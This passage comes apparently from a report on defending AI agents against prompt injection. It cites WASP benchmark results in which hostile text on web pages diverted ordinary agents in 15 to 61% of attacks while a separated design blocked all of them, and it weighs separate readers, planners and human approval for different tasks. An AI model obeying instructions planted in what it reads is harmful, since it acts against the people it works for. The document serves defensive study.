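Separation interferes least with an agent's work when the user's request determines the steps. Kolluri and colleagues tested this on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent posts a comment or votes on a web page while hostile text on the page tries to redirect it. Prudentia needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while 15 to 61% of attacks diverted the ordinary agent, depending on the model and website. Prudentia's completion rate was at least as high as the ordinary agent's in all eight combinations of model and website, and it took about as many turns. Separation helped with the task itself here because the ordinary agent often lost track of what it was doing after reading the hostile text.

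Separate readers also suit research across many long documents. They can work in parallel, each can discard its document after answering, and the documents don't add to the cost of every later call in the main thread. For a few short emails, a shared thread is cheaper and better for follow-up questions. An agent that can't take consequential actions, such as one that only answers questions for the employee who asked, has little need for separation.

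The supplier's invoice falls in between, because the steps are known but the account number may have to come from the document. A separated planner handles this well if someone approves new account numbers, which takes little work when most payments go to accounts the company has already confirmed.

Writing software or a long contract suits a single agent that makes all the changes and sees all the earlier decisions, with separate readers for outside material. A fixed plan works badly when the next step depends on what a document says, as when a customer's email could require any of a dozen responses, and the AgentDyn results suggest that current defences make the agent much less useful. An operator could let one agent read such a document in full and draft the response, then have a person decide whether to send it.
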